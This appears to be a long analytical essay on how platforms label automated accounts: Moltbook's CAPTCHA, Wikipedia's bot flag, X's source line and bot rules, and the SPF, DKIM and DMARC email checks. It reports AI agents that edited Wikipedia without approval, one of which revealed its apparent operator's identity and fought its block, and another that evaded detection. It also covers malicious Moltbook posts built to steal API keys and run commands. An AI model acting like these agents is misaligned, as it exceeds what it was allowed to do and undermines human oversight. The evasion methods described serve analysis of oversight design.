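On 31 January, two accounts that probably had the same operator flooded Moltbook with 7,179 posts, 4,999 of them in a single minute. 10a Labs report that the site introduced its first test for agents in the following days. The test was a CAPTCHA, a kind of puzzle that websites normally use to keep software out, intended here to admit only software. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that from 25 February the site's instructions required agents to solve a maths puzzle before a new post became public.

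A correct answer to the puzzle doesn't show who wrote the post. As 10a Labs point out, a person can solve it by hand or with a language model. An agent can also solve it itself and then post what its owner dictated. Real agents sometimes fail, too. According to *Autoreflection*, Moltbook briefly suspended eudaemon_0 for failing a challenge, then reinstated it.

Zerhoudi and colleagues compared the weeks before and after 25 February. Posts per day rose from 12,176 to 31,629, and the share flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%. The share of posts with "verified" status fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, while the share still pending rose from 28.7% to 66.8%. Moltbook relaxed its rules on following other agents at the same time, so the puzzle may not have caused the increase in spam. The spam rate is also a poor test of a puzzle meant to exclude people, since a spammer's software can pass it. The number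 of human-written posts the puzzle stopped would be a better test, but nobody seems to have measured it.

A simpler rule had a clearer effect. On 8 February, Moltbook limited each new agent to three posts and 20 comments in its first 24 hours. New agents' average number of first-day actions fell by 88%, from 32.9 to 4.0, almost entirely because they commented less. Moltbook could enforce this limit without knowing who was writing.

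Some harms depend little on whether a person or an agent wrote the post. 10a Labs classified 3,378 of 228,684 posts as malicious, including attempts to steal API keys and commands that would run untrusted software on the reader's computer. An agent that obeys such a command endangers its owner in either case.

### After Meta bought the site

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026 and hired Schlicht and his co-founder, Ben Parr (Fortune, 2026). In a forum thread about the purchase, 3rodents quoted a description of the site as "a registry where agents are verified and tethered to human owners", but could find no verification beyond a login link to X. That link gives other users a public handle to follow up, which RentAHuman's poster IDs don't. However, 30.9% of the 18,651 owner accounts that Li identified on X had no followers, which suggests that many were throwaway accounts and may reveal little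 about their owners.

Moltbook still used the puzzle after the sale. When Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents on the site that spring for *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, agents had five minutes to solve it, and ten failures led to suspension. By then Moltbook counted more than 200,000 "human-verified" agents. The term fits registration, where a person vouches for an agent, but it doesn't mean that an AI decided what to post.

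Wilson and colleagues' own agents show how much a person can decide in advance. Each ran on a timer, and four differed from the default agent only in a file describing their personality. "Oracle", which the researchers told to speak rarely, averaged 9 words per post or comment, while "Explainer" averaged 261. Neither a puzzle nor a timing test would detect this kind of influence, because the software was posting by itself.

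Researchers still differ over how far to trust the agent label. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026, revised in October) analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active accounts, and describes the site as populated exclusively by AI agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) is more cautious. It notes that the study didn't check whether every account was non-human, and it limits its conclusions to text that reads as if an agent had written it.

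## Wikipedia's bot flag and the agents that edited without it

Moltbook treated anyone who could send a request with a key as an agent. English Wikipedia gives an account its bot label, called the bot flag, only after other editors have reviewed what its software will do and who will answer for it. Bots make about 15% of all edits, according to an estimate that Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) cite in their study of nearly 25 years of editing.

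The bot flag belongs to an account, so it isn't strictly a channel label. A program that edits from an ordinary account doesn't get the flag just for using Wikipedia's API. The flag does show that software made an edit, which is what readers usually want to learn from a channel label, but only if the software's operator has applied for it.

### How a bot gets the flag

Wikipedia's bot policy, as of May 2024, defines a bot as a tool that makes changes without further human decisions once someone has launched it. A tool that leaves each decision to a person counts as assisted editing, which normally needs no approval. The Bot Approvals Group decides unclear cases. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) describes the group as a standing committee of bot developers and other editors that has existed in some form since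 2004.

The operator first creates a separate account for the bot, usually with a name ending in "Bot". The bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's own account. Other editors can use that account to contact the operator and inspect years of past edits, even if it is under a pseudonym.

The operator then files a public request that states precisely what the bot will do, how often it will run and whether a person will assist it. The group expects the operator to be an editor in good standing who has experience with that kind of task. The operator must also show that the bot is harmless and useful, and that other editors agree the task should be done.

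If the request looks sound, a member of the group typically approves a short trial, during which the operator reviews the bot's edits and fixes any mistakes. The group can skip the trial for simple, uncontroversial tasks. After a successful trial, the group approves the task. A bureaucrat, an editor who can change other accounts' rights, then adds the bot's account to the "bot" user group.

Approval covers a task, and a completely new task usually needs a new request. In February 2013 Adam Shoreland, who ran a bot called Addbot, filed his 32nd request under that account. He wanted to remove redundant links between Wikipedia's language editions, since a central database called Wikidata now held those links. Members of the group discussed and approved the request within two days. That March, Addbot undid 146,614 contributions by other bots in 20 days.

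Geiger and Halfaker use this case to criticise an earlier study that counted bots undoing each other's edits and concluded that the bots were fighting. By that measure, Addbot was the most aggressive bot on record. Its request page shows that it was doing an agreed job that made the other bots' work unnecessary. An outsider could not have learned this from the edit data alone.

After approval, operators have to answer editors' questions and repair any damage their bots cause, and the group can withdraw its approval if they don't. Any administrator can also block a bot that malfunctions or goes beyond its task. A bot loses its flag if both it and its operator have been inactive for two years. Wikipedia's bot policy quotes an editor who compares approval to a driving licence, since operators can get into trouble for running a bot without it even if the bot works well, and having it doesn't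 excuse harm.

These rules meet most of Bovens's requirements for accountability. Editors know whom to ask, the operator has to answer, and the operator can lose an approval that took effort to get. A Wikipedia operator who loses approval has to persuade the same committee again, with the failure on record, while a RentAHuman poster whose ID is banned can make another with one command.

Editors can also demand changes to a bot that is working as intended. *The Lives of Bots* (Geiger, 2011) describes HagermanBot, which began in December 2006 to add signatures to comments that people had left unsigned. Wikipedians had long asked each other to sign comments, and some editors already added missing signatures by hand. Many still objected when software did it immediately and every time. During the dispute, one administrator said that "bots ought to be better behaved than people". The eventual compromise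 let people opt out.

### A privilege that lowers scrutiny

"Bot flag" can mean membership of the bot user group or a mark on a single edit, and an account generally has to be in the group to mark its edits. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where developers track work on Wikipedia's software, a program that saves an edit through the API can mark it as a bot edit, and the software stores the mark in the `rc_bot` field of its recent-changes table. Volunteers check the recent-changes list for vandalism and mistakes, and the list leaves out marked edits by default. The software also relaxes some technical limits for accounts in the group.

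The flag therefore makes an edit less likely to be reviewed. Geiger writes that flagged edits disappear from the lists "so that editors do not review them". This is practical because a bot that fixes 10,000 links would otherwise crowd other edits off the page. The policy gives this reduced scrutiny as one reason for holding bots to high standards before they run.

People who propose labels for AI agents usually expect a label to make others more careful. The bot flag makes others less careful, which is safe only because the review comes first. In the earlier inequality, L is negative for an operator with an acceptable task, since the label lets the bot work faster and without constant checking. A bureaucrat has to grant the flag, so a dishonest operator would need to deceive a committee that has watched a trial.

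An operator could still get approval for one task and then use the bot for another. Geiger and Halfaker mention a case on German Wikipedia where a developer caused a controversy by expanding a bot beyond its approved task. The flag would make such edits harder to notice, because it applies to the whole account, not just the approved task.

The flag also doesn't show who chose the words. In 2006 a bot called AntiVandalBot stood for election to Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee, which settles the hardest disputes between editors. The candidate statement boasted that the bot had no intelligence and never tired. Its operator, an administrator called Tawker, denied acting through it and joked that it had become self-aware. The episode resembles Moltbook in that a person used a software account to pose as a machine with opinions. But everyone on Wikipedia knew who ran the bot, so annoyed editors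 knew whom to complain to. Under current policy, operators should not use a bot's account to reply to messages about the bot.

The flag can also carry over from one site to another. Wikipedia's change lists can include edits made on Wikidata, where bots make about 90% of changes, according to *Add bot flag to change propagation parameter*, a 2025 request on Wikimedia Phabricator. The request reported that the flag was missing when those edits appeared on Wikipedia, which would have stopped editors there from filtering them out. A developer later found that the flag was carrying over correctly. This works because the two sites share software and an owner. The operators of other websites have no reason to recognise Wikipedia's flag.

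### What the flag misses

Wikipedia records page deletions, page protections and user blocks in a log separate from edits. Nobody can mark these actions individually as a bot's, according to a request on Wikimedia Phabricator for such marks. The recent-changes page can filter out logged actions by accounts in the bot group, but if an administrator runs a script from an ordinary account, the script's deletions look the same as deletions made by hand. The log page doesn't show whether an account is a bot.

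This gap matters because a mistaken deletion or block can do more harm than a mistaken spelling correction. Wikipedia has a stricter process for bots with administrator rights. The operator must already be an administrator, the community has to approve the task, and the group can demand to see the code. The policy relies on that review and on close monitoring by the operator because the log gives readers so little help.

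Some legitimate bots don't have the flag either. A bot on trial runs before a bureaucrat has granted it the flag, which lets other editors see its edits. Editors sometimes have good reason to leave a bot unflagged, such as wanting people to notice what it does. Under the policy, unflagged bots should edit more slowly than flagged ones, because their edits show up on watchlists, the lists of pages that individual editors follow. A missing flag can therefore mean that a person made the edit, that an approved bot made it, or that someone is running software without permission.

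Researchers who want to separate bots from people need much more than the flag. Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues combined four sources: the current list of accounts in each user group, the list of former members, a list of unflagged bots that volunteers maintain, and a Wikipedia category for bots. The sources didn't match, and the researchers could retrieve account IDs for only 1,710 (79%) of the 2,164 bots listed in the category. They suggest that some of the missing accounts had never visited English Wikipedia. They also expect their combined list to be incomplete.

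All four sources depend on someone having already identified the account as a bot. In 2018, Hall, Terveen and Halfaker instead looked for Wikidata edits that the site recorded as human but that software had probably made. According to Reeves and Simperl's *Machines in the Margins* (2025), they used indicators such as how frequently an account edited and how much its edit comments varied. A simple script tends to edit faster than a person and leave the same comment every time.

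Reeves and Simperl report that machine-learning models have had some success in finding fully automated accounts, but that people who use semi-automated tools are still hard to identify. AI agents make edit timing and edit comments less useful as indicators, because an agent can wait as long as its operator likes between edits and a language model can easily write a new comment for each one.

Nobody has counted the automated edits that lack the flag, so we don't know what share of automated edits it covers. Even a high share could mislead. Suppose that labelled bots make 15% of all edits and hidden agents make 1%. The flag then covers 15/16 of automated edits, or about 94%. Most bots fix pages, add links or do administrative work, as Reeves and Simperl note, and bots that generate content make far fewer edits. If the hidden 1% were all new article text, the flag could cover 94% of automated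 edits but hardly any of the automated writing.

### TomWikiAssist

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles, including one on Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future. *TomWikiAssist*, a newsletter article from The Wikipedian, gives the fullest account of what followed. It reports that the agent matched the pace and volume of human editors, so the usual signs of a bot were missing.

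Volunteers who check new articles recognised the agent's writing as AI-generated and raised the matter on 6 March. According to ForkLog, SecretSpectre was the first editor to notice and contacted the account, which immediately admitted that it was an AI agent. The agent was built with Claude, Anthropic's language model, and ran on OpenClaw, the program behind most Moltbook agents. It then added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its own content.

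This notice was a self-declared label and, as far as anyone knows, an accurate one. It didn't meet Wikipedia's requirements, because the policy makes a human operator responsible for a bot, and an agent can't take on that responsibility by posting a notice. The notice also came after editors had found the agent. Ilyas Lebleu, who edits under the name Chaotic Enby, blocked the account as an unapproved bot.

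The approval system made blocking the agent an easy decision. Under the policy, any administrator may immediately block an account that performs automated tasks without approval, and doesn't have to show that the edits were bad. Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026) quotes a blog post in which the agent said that it hadn't filed for approval and that the block was "fair".

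In the same post, the agent claimed to have been editing for weeks and "at scale", which doesn't fit well with The Wikipedian's description of a new account working at human pace. What an agent says about its own history isn't strong evidence, and "scale" may just mean several articles. If it had been active for weeks, the volunteers took longer to notice it than the dates suggest.

Less than a week after blocking the account, the editor asked on its talk page what the agent was for. Blocked accounts can usually still edit their own talk pages, and the agent replied at length the next day. It also gave the full name of its supposed operator. The Wikipedian points out that this put the editors in a difficult position. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing people's real identities, and nobody could tell whether the name was right or whether any human was responsible for the disclosure.

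The agent then posted a complaint about the editors' conduct, arguing in part that asking who operated it was an attack on a private individual. It also objected to some editors' attempts to stop it by technical means. It lost the right to edit its talk page and continued its complaints on a blog and on Moltbook. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes it insisting that it had chosen and written the articles itself.

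The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of the financial firm Covexent. According to Gizmodo, he told 404 Media that important material was missing from Wikipedia and that he thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an overreaction and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who ran the agent. He also said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about its experience.

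The agent's account and Jacobs's are compatible. He told it to edit Wikipedia, and it said it picked the subjects and made the changes without his approval. That is enough to make it a bot under the policy, whose test is whether a person decided on each change. It is less clear who came up with the angry blog posts, but that doesn't affect whether the block was justified.

### Could the agent have had a flag?

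Jacobs didn't ask for approval, but he would have had little chance of getting it. Under the policy, unsupervised bots shouldn't make changes that depend on context and would normally need human attention, such as correcting spelling and grammar. There are exceptions, for instance where the operator can show that there will be no false positives. But if unsupervised bots generally aren't allowed to correct spelling, an agent that chooses its own topics and writes whole articles is well outside what the group would approve.

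So an operator like Jacobs could either give up the plan or run the agent without a flag. The rule can stop an honest operator who reads it, but someone who doesn't read it or doesn't care can create an ordinary account and start editing.

Wikipedia's editors had been discussing this problem since mid-February in a thread about protection against AI agents, which drew more than 140 comments from over 36 people. According to The Wikipedian, they disagreed about whether the existing rules were enough. Some argued that the rule against bot-like editing covers agents, whatever technology they use. Others replied that an agent can cause trouble without editing quickly or making many edits.

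Both groups have a point. The policy's definition of a bot doesn't depend on speed, so it covers a slow agent. But a slow agent is harder to detect, because editors had learned to notice bots by how fast and repetitively they worked.

Some participants wondered whether TomWikiAssist was a person pretending to be an agent. One editor replied that it made no practical difference, since Wikipedia would respond the same way to either. Wikipedia's editors only needed to decide whether the account should keep editing, and it had identified itself as an unapproved bot. On Moltbook, the same doubt undermines almost every claim about what agents do.

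### An agent that disclosed nothing

On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, on the administrators' incident noticeboard. According to The Wikipedian, it was adding machine-generated text to a range of articles, and its traffic came through home internet connections, which made it look like an ordinary visitor. The account ignored warnings but stopped editing after the report, and an administrator blocked it.

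The evidence that HermeneuticMind was an agent is weaker, because nobody admitted it and no operator was named. A person who pasted a chatbot's text into the edit form and never read the talk page could have left much the same traces. The editors could still block the account for adding bad text and ignoring warnings, whether a person or an agent was responsible. But they had nobody to ask for an explanation, and if the same operator returned under another name, they could only hope to recognise the writing.

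The comparison gives future operators little reason to be open. Both agents were blocked, but TomWikiAssist, which answered questions, also drew long arguments and press coverage that named its operator. HermeneuticMind said nothing, and its operator lost only a free account. Two cases can't establish a pattern, and some of the trouble came from TomWikiAssist's own complaints.

Editors found both accounts because of how the accounts wrote. This doesn't show that editors find most agents, since nobody would have counted an agent whose prose attracted no attention. The Wikipedian makes a similar point, and quotes an editor who would bet that anyone in the thread could create an agent to edit Wikipedia undetected.

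### The rule on machine-written text

On 20 March 2026, the day after the report on HermeneuticMind, English Wikipedia adopted a guideline that prohibits using large language models to generate or rewrite article content. The earlier rule had only prohibited generating new articles from scratch (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). TomWikiAssist's new articles had therefore broken the earlier rule, but that rule didn't cover its changes to existing articles.

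There are two exceptions. Editors can use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the suggestions and the model adds no content of its own. They can also use one to help translate an article from another language edition into English, though according to Quartz they must know the source language well enough.

Maiberg, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, gives a vote of 40 to 2, which is consistent with Adair's report that more than 40 editors took part in the discussion. The result was lopsided, but it came from a small part of the community. Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026), in *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, report that Lebleu, who had blocked TomWikiAssist, also proposed the guideline, with help from a group of volunteers who clean up AI-generated text. Lebleu said that an earlier guideline had seemed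 unlikely to last because editors were divided on the subject, but that the mood was shifting from cautious optimism to worry.

Agents were part of that worry. Lebleu told Adair that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and cause disruption on a larger scale than a human editor, even one using a language model. The guideline, however, applies to text, whether an agent wrote it or a person pasted it in, so editors can remove it without first working out who submitted it.

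This is an advantage over a rule that depends on identifying agents. But editors must instead identify machine-written prose, where they can also make mistakes, and honest writers with a stiff style may have to defend themselves. The signs that exposed TomWikiAssist will probably become less reliable as models improve. An agent that only moves pages or changes categories writes hardly any text, so for those actions Wikipedia still depends on the bot policy.

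The guideline also applies only to English Wikipedia, and other editions have treated automated writing very differently. Reeves and Simperl report that software generated more than half of the articles in the Serbo-Croatian and Vietnamese editions. One user generated over a million articles in the Egyptian Arabic edition, and their quality is disputed. The first Wikipedia bot also wrote articles, using US census results. Those bots worked from structured data, so editors could examine the source and the template in advance. When an agent picks a topic and writes freely, reviewers have much less to examine before approving it.

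English Wikipedia has since begun using edit filters to check for possible AI-generated writing (from December 2025) and possible AI-sourced citations (from September 2026). In September 2026, its visual editor also began to warn people who paste text containing traces from popular chatbots. The warning may well help newcomers who don't know the rule, but it won't reach a program that edits through the API, because such a program never opens the visual editor.

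### Unapproved edits from a company's agents

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, announced it had found unapproved edits to its wikis by agents it believes OpenAI operated. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) reports that none of the edits were on pages visible to general readers and almost all involved testing. The Foundation also linked the agents to heavy traffic that may have contributed to a partial outage in May. *Wikimedia links OpenAI agents to an outage and unauthorized activity* (Holt, 2026) quotes the Foundation as "deeply concerned" about the effect of such agents on platforms like its own.

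The edits seem to have done little damage, and English Wikipedia's policy allows a few automated test edits without approval on pages such as the sandbox, where people can practise. But an approval process should be able to reach a large company with lawyers and a public reputation, and these agents edited without approval. The Foundation had to investigate to identify a likely operator, and still wrote only that it "believes" OpenAI ran them. An approved bot's user page would have listed the operator's account from the start.

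## Twitter and X: the "posted via" line and its removal

A Wikipedia bot has a flag only if its operator applied for one. Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and later renamed X, automatically added a channel label to posts for years. The label was a short line near the date, such as "Twitter for iPhone", that named the software used to send the post.

The earliest version of the label was self-declared. In October 2007 a developer complained on Twitter's mailing list that posts sent through the API were always labelled "from web". To change the label, developers had to email Alex Payne, a Twitter engineer. *A Little Twitter Developer History* (Parecki, 2014) reproduces the messages about an app called "untied". Payne asked for a link, Parecki sent one to an unfinished site, and three minutes later Payne told him to start sending the word "untied" with each post. Twitter had approved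 the name, but the program supplied it, so another program could presumably have sent the same word.

Twitter closed this system to new apps in April 2009. Williams (2009) announced in *Deprecation of source parameter registration* that new apps would have to use OAuth, in which a user authorises an app and the app identifies itself with its own credential. The server could then look up the app's name from the credential. That made the line a platform-assigned label, except for older apps, which could keep sending their approved names.

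The developer still chose the name that the server looked up. Gerlitz and Rieder (2018), in *Tweets Are Not Created Equal*, found that Twitter asked for a name, a description and a website, but didn't check the website, enforce strict naming rules or review the app. Developers could also change the name later. Dolson, in *Twitter source label*, told a user of a WordPress plugin that the line would show whatever name the user had given the app at registration. Users of the plugin registered their own apps, so the same software could appear under many names.

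As on Mastodon, the line reliably showed which registered app had sent a post, but the app's name could mislead. A developer could have registered a spam tool as "Family Photos". Even official names were easy to misread. Twitter's help page *How to Tweet* explained that "Twitter for Advertisers" meant that someone had created the post in Twitter's advertising tool, not that anyone had paid to promote it.

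### What the line showed about automation

Twitter dropped the line from its website in August 2012, which The Next Web (2012) described as part of an effort to draw attention to Twitter's own apps. The line came back in December 2018, according to 9to5Mac (2018). In between, the API still returned the app's name in a field called "source", so researchers could collect it.

Gerlitz and Rieder used that field to study 31.7 million posts, a 1% random sample from one week in June 2014. They found 75,096 different source names, some of them clearly machine-generated. Twitter's iPhone and Android apps sent just over half of the posts. The 20 most common sources also included tools for automatic posting, such as dlvr.it and TweetAdder, and their posts looked very different from those sent by phone.

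| Source | Posts with links | Posts with hashtags | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter for iPhone | 4.9% | 11.0% | 25.3% |
| Twitter's website | 10.3% | 17.2% | 21.4% |
| Hootsuite, a tool for marketing teams | 61.5% | 35.1% | 5.2% |
| TweetAdder | 64.6% | 54.1% | 0.0% |
| dlvr.it | 94.3% | 27.6% | 0.0% |
| Instagram | 100.0% | 39.1% | 0.0% |

These patterns are not a test for bots. By these measures Instagram looks at least as mechanical as dlvr.it, but a person had chosen to share each Instagram post on Twitter. Hootsuite's customers could write posts by hand or schedule them in bulk, and the source name was the same either way. Gerlitz and Rieder conclude that automation is a matter of degree. They didn't build a bot detector, so their study gives no error rate for identifying bots from the source field.

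The field was more useful for finding out who was behind a popular topic. The automation tool dlvr.it sent 0.81% of all posts in the sample but 11.8% of those with the hashtag #love. Many links in those posts led to unrelated promotions, so spammers were apparently using the hashtag to get attention, which a count of #love posts alone would not have shown.

Even when Twitter knew which tool people were using, it couldn't stop the tool quickly. In 2012 Twitter sued the makers of five tools, including TweetAdder, for enabling spam and automation. Two years later, TweetAdder was still among the 20 most common sources. The lawsuit led to its closure in 2015.

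### Two phones on Donald Trump's account

The best-known use of the source field concerned people rather than bots. In *Text analysis of Trump's tweets*, a 2016 post on the blog Variance Explained, David Robinson tested a popular theory that Trump wrote his account's Android posts and his campaign staff wrote its iPhone posts. Trump was already known to use a Samsung Galaxy, an Android phone. Robinson downloaded the account's recent posts and used the source field to sort them into 762 from Android and 628 from iPhone.

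The Android posts came more often in the morning, and the iPhone posts in the afternoon and early evening. Almost all the posts that copied someone else's words into quotation marks came from the Android phone. Robinson set those aside and found that the iPhone posts were 38 times as likely to contain a picture or link.

To compare tone, he matched the words against a dictionary that links words to emotions. The Android posts used about 40–80% more words associated with anger, fear, sadness, disgust and other negative feelings. The use of positive words did not clearly differ.

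This is good evidence that different people were using the two phones. But the source field couldn't identify them, and Robinson needed outside knowledge of Trump's phone to attribute the Android posts to him. He also noticed iPhone posts that sounded just like Trump, who may have dictated them or borrowed the phone. The title of Robinson's post therefore overstates the finding a little when it says the analysis "confirms" that Trump wrote only the Android half.

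Robinson returned to the question in Variance Explained's *Trump’s Android and iPhone tweets, one year later*. A software bug had limited his first download to about half the posts he could have retrieved, so this time he used an archive of 31,548 posts going back to 2009. The new data suggested that several people might have used each of the other devices, but that only Trump had ever posted from the Android phone.

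The method stopped working in March 2017, when Trump switched to an iPhone, because "Twitter for iPhone" could now mean either Trump or his staff. The source line was still accurate, and Trump hadn't been trying to hide anything.

### A label for "good bots"

On 9 September 2021 Twitter began testing a separate label for automated accounts. SoyaCincau (2021) described it as a robot icon with the words "Automated by" and the bot maker's username. Twitter's *The secret world of good bots* explains the label by citing company research, which found that people trusted content more when they knew more about who was sharing it, starting with whether the account was human or automated. In February 2022 Twitter opened the label to everyone running a bot, according to Engadget's *All Twitter bot accounts can now include a label* (2022).

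This label gave readers more information than the source line did, because it marked the account as a bot and linked it to an account run by a person. But Ayrshare's *Twitter Launches “Automated” Label for Bots* quotes Twitter as saying that the label was "opt-in only" and that the company wouldn't audit the accounts that adopted it.

If Twitter was right that openness increased trust, the operator of an earthquake alert account had a good reason to use the label, but someone running 50 accounts that posed as satisfied customers would have ruined the scheme by labelling them.

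### Removing the source line

Musk announced in November 2022 that Twitter would stop showing which device a post came from. He called the line a "waste of screen space & compute" and said "Literally no one even knows why we did that". Android Central's *Elon Musk teases the end of 'Twitter for iPhone' labels on tweets* pointed out that Twitter's help pages explained why it was there. Some users suspected that Musk was embarrassed because the line had shown him criticising Apple from an iPhone, but Newsweek noted that he had planned the change since shortly after buying the company.

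The line disappeared that December. On 20 December Twitter also removed the source field from the data its API returned, according to X's *Changelog*. Saving screen space can't explain removing the field, though saving computing power might. Without the field, researchers could no longer repeat Gerlitz and Rieder's study on new posts. The company presumably still knew which app had sent each post, since apps had to identify themselves to the server.

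In 2023 the company ended free access to the API with little warning, then restored some of it. According to aggregoctt's *X pulls the ability to like and follow*, the cheapest of the new paid plans could do little more than support "good bots". Reddit also began charging for API access that year. A fee makes bulk spam through the API more expensive, but it also adds to L, the cost of staying in the channel where the platform can identify the app. Operators can avoid the fee by running an agent through the ordinary website.

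### What X shows now

X brought back a limited channel label in November 2025, in a panel called "About this account". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reports that X presented the panel as a way of "securing the integrity of the global town square". Users open it by clicking an account's join date. According to Indicator, the panel shows the account's country or region, how many times its username has changed, and how it connects to X, for instance through the web or a particular country's app store.

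The panel immediately exposed some misleading accounts. Axios (2025) found that one account calling itself the biggest Ivanka Trump news fan page on X was connected through the Nigerian app store. X warns that recent travel can affect the country shown, and NDTV reported that users complained about accuracy.

The panel is less useful than the old source line for detecting agents. It describes the whole account, so it can't show that a person wrote one post and a scheduling tool sent the next. In addition, "web" still covers both people and browser agents.

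The "Automated" label began as optional, but X's *Developer Guidelines* now require operators of bots that use the API to switch it on, name themselves in the bot's profile and link the bot to an account that a person manages. If they comply, other users can see whom to ask about a bot, much as they can on Wikipedia. But X still relies on operators to apply the label themselves, and its *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, don't mention the label.

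One kind of bot has a stronger label. X's *Manage bot accounts with the Chat API* describes accounts that developers create through the API and that carry the words "Automated by" followed by the owner's username. X itself seems to set this label. These accounts have no password, so nobody can log in to one through the website, and acting as the bot requires its secret token. Every action by such an account should therefore come from a labelled bot, but an operator can avoid the label by opening an ordinary account.

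### Limits on automated replies

X has also begun to restrict what software can do through the API. Since 23 February 2026, a program can reply to a post through the API only if the post's author has mentioned the program's account or quoted one of its posts (PiunikaWeb, 2026). X said it made the change because spammers had widely used API replies to push generated text into conversations, according to Roboin's *X cracks down on engagement-farming AI slop with API reply limits* (2026). X's written rules also limit bots to one automated reply per interaction and require anyone running an AI reply bot to get X's written approval first.

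The reply limit works without an accurate label because the server detects that a request came through the API and blocks it, whatever the profile shows. A bot can still answer people who summon it by name. But the limit presumably also stops a person from posting an unprompted reply in another company's app, and it doesn't stop an agent that replies through the website.

X relies on detection and bans to deal with agents on its website. Its automation rules forbid scripting the site and warn that doing so "may" lead to permanent suspension, while the *Developer Guidelines* present suspension as certain. In February 2026 Nikita Bier, X's head of product, warned more broadly that "if a human is not tapping on the screen", X will probably suspend the account and all associated accounts, even if the operator is just experimenting (quoted in Social Media Today). Taken literally, this would cover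 the labelled bots that X's rules allow.

The threat to associated accounts raises S, the operator's loss if caught, above the value of a throwaway account, but only if X can tell which accounts are associated.

Bier said X had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies, according to Search Engine Journal. In April 2026 he said X was suspending 208 bots a minute, according to Roboin's *X may continue its ban wave* (2026), or about 300,000 a day if that rate held. These are the company's own counts, and they don't show how many bots remained or how many of the suspended accounts belonged to people. PiunikaWeb describes users who complained of vague notices and instant rejections of their appeals, including one who had lost an account with 249,000 followers.

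### AI-run accounts in an ordinary browser

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used 1,120 AI-run accounts on X's website from 5 to 28 November 2024 to study which posts X recommends to different users. The language model GPT-4o read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on, and browser automation carried out the choice. The accounts saw posts more than 200,000 times in total but published nothing.

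The main text of Morosini and colleagues' paper doesn't mention X labelling any of these accounts as automated. This is weak evidence that X didn't label them, because the researchers weren't testing for labels. But it is consistent with *About automated account labels*, where X explains that the label appears when someone who manages the account turns it on. X could lock accounts until they verified an email address, or suspend them, but other users wouldn't learn from a lock that software was running the account. Someone who received a like or follow from one of the 1,120 accounts would probably have seen no label. The old source line wouldn't have helped, because it applied to posts and not to likes or follows.

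The experiment predates the 2026 crackdown, so X may now catch more accounts like these. X's current rules make no exception for research through a browser. But Morosini and colleagues used a browser to see the feed as an ordinary user would, so operators who want to check what X recommends to people have a legitimate reason to avoid the channel where X requires a label.

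## Email: proving the sending domain without proving a human sender

X can label a post because every post goes through X's own servers. Email has no central operator, and anyone can set up a mail server. For decades any program could put any address in the "From" line, and receiving servers mostly accepted it. Engineers have since added three checks, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, which together let the receiving server confirm that the domain in the From line (the part of the address after the @) authorised the message. None of them shows whether a person or a program wrote it.

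### Three checks on one message

Suppose a bank that owns the domain northbank.example emails a statement to a customer. The message has two sender addresses. The customer sees the one in the From line. The other is a return address for bounce notices, which the bank's server gives to the receiving server when it delivers the message.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the return address. The bank uses the DNS, the internet's public directory of domain names, to publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the server connecting to it is on that list. In *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of 12 million domains, 56.5% published such a list. In the current DMARC standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, Herr and Levine (2026) warn that many lists cover huge ranges of server addresses, so a stranger who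 can send from one of those addresses would pass too.

DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) is a signed label. The bank's server adds a signature and the bank's domain name to the message. The receiving server then checks the signature against a public key that the bank publishes in the DNS. If someone changes the signed text in transit, the check fails.

Neither check protects the From line by itself. A forger can use a return address at his own domain, sign with his own key and pass both checks, even though the From line names the bank. DMARC closes this gap by having the receiving server check whether the domain in the From line matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. By default a subdomain counts, so a signature from news.northbank.example would match northbank.example.

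The bank also publishes a policy for mail that uses its name but fails the checks, which can be "none" (no preference), "quarantine" (treat the message as suspicious) or "reject". It can ask receiving servers for regular reports on mail sent in its name, which help it find forgeries and its own badly configured servers.

Here is how the checks treat the real statement and two frauds:

| | Real statement | Forged statement | Lookalike statement |
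|---|---|---|---|
| Domain in the From line | northbank.example | northbank.example | northbank-alerts.example |
| Domain that passes SPF and DKIM | northbank.example | The forger's own domain | northbank-alerts.example |
| Do they match? | Yes | No | Yes |
| DMARC result | Pass | Fail | Pass |

If the bank's policy is "reject", the forged statement will probably never reach the customer. The lookalike passes DMARC because a fraudster bought northbank-alerts.example that morning and set up its records correctly. The result is accurate, since the domain's owner did send the message, but the customer wrongly assumes that the owner is the bank. Herr and Levine place lookalike domains outside DMARC's scope, along with false display names (the names that mail programs show beside or instead of the address).

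DMARC doesn't check the part of the address before the @ either. A clerk, a billing program and an AI agent could all send mail through the bank's server, and their messages would pass in the same way.

### Forwarding, and the 2026 standard

Legitimate mail can fail these checks. The customer may have given the bank an old university address that forwards everything to her real mailbox. Her mail provider then receives the statement from the university's server, which isn't on the bank's list, so SPF usually fails. The DKIM signature normally stays valid, and one match is enough for DMARC.

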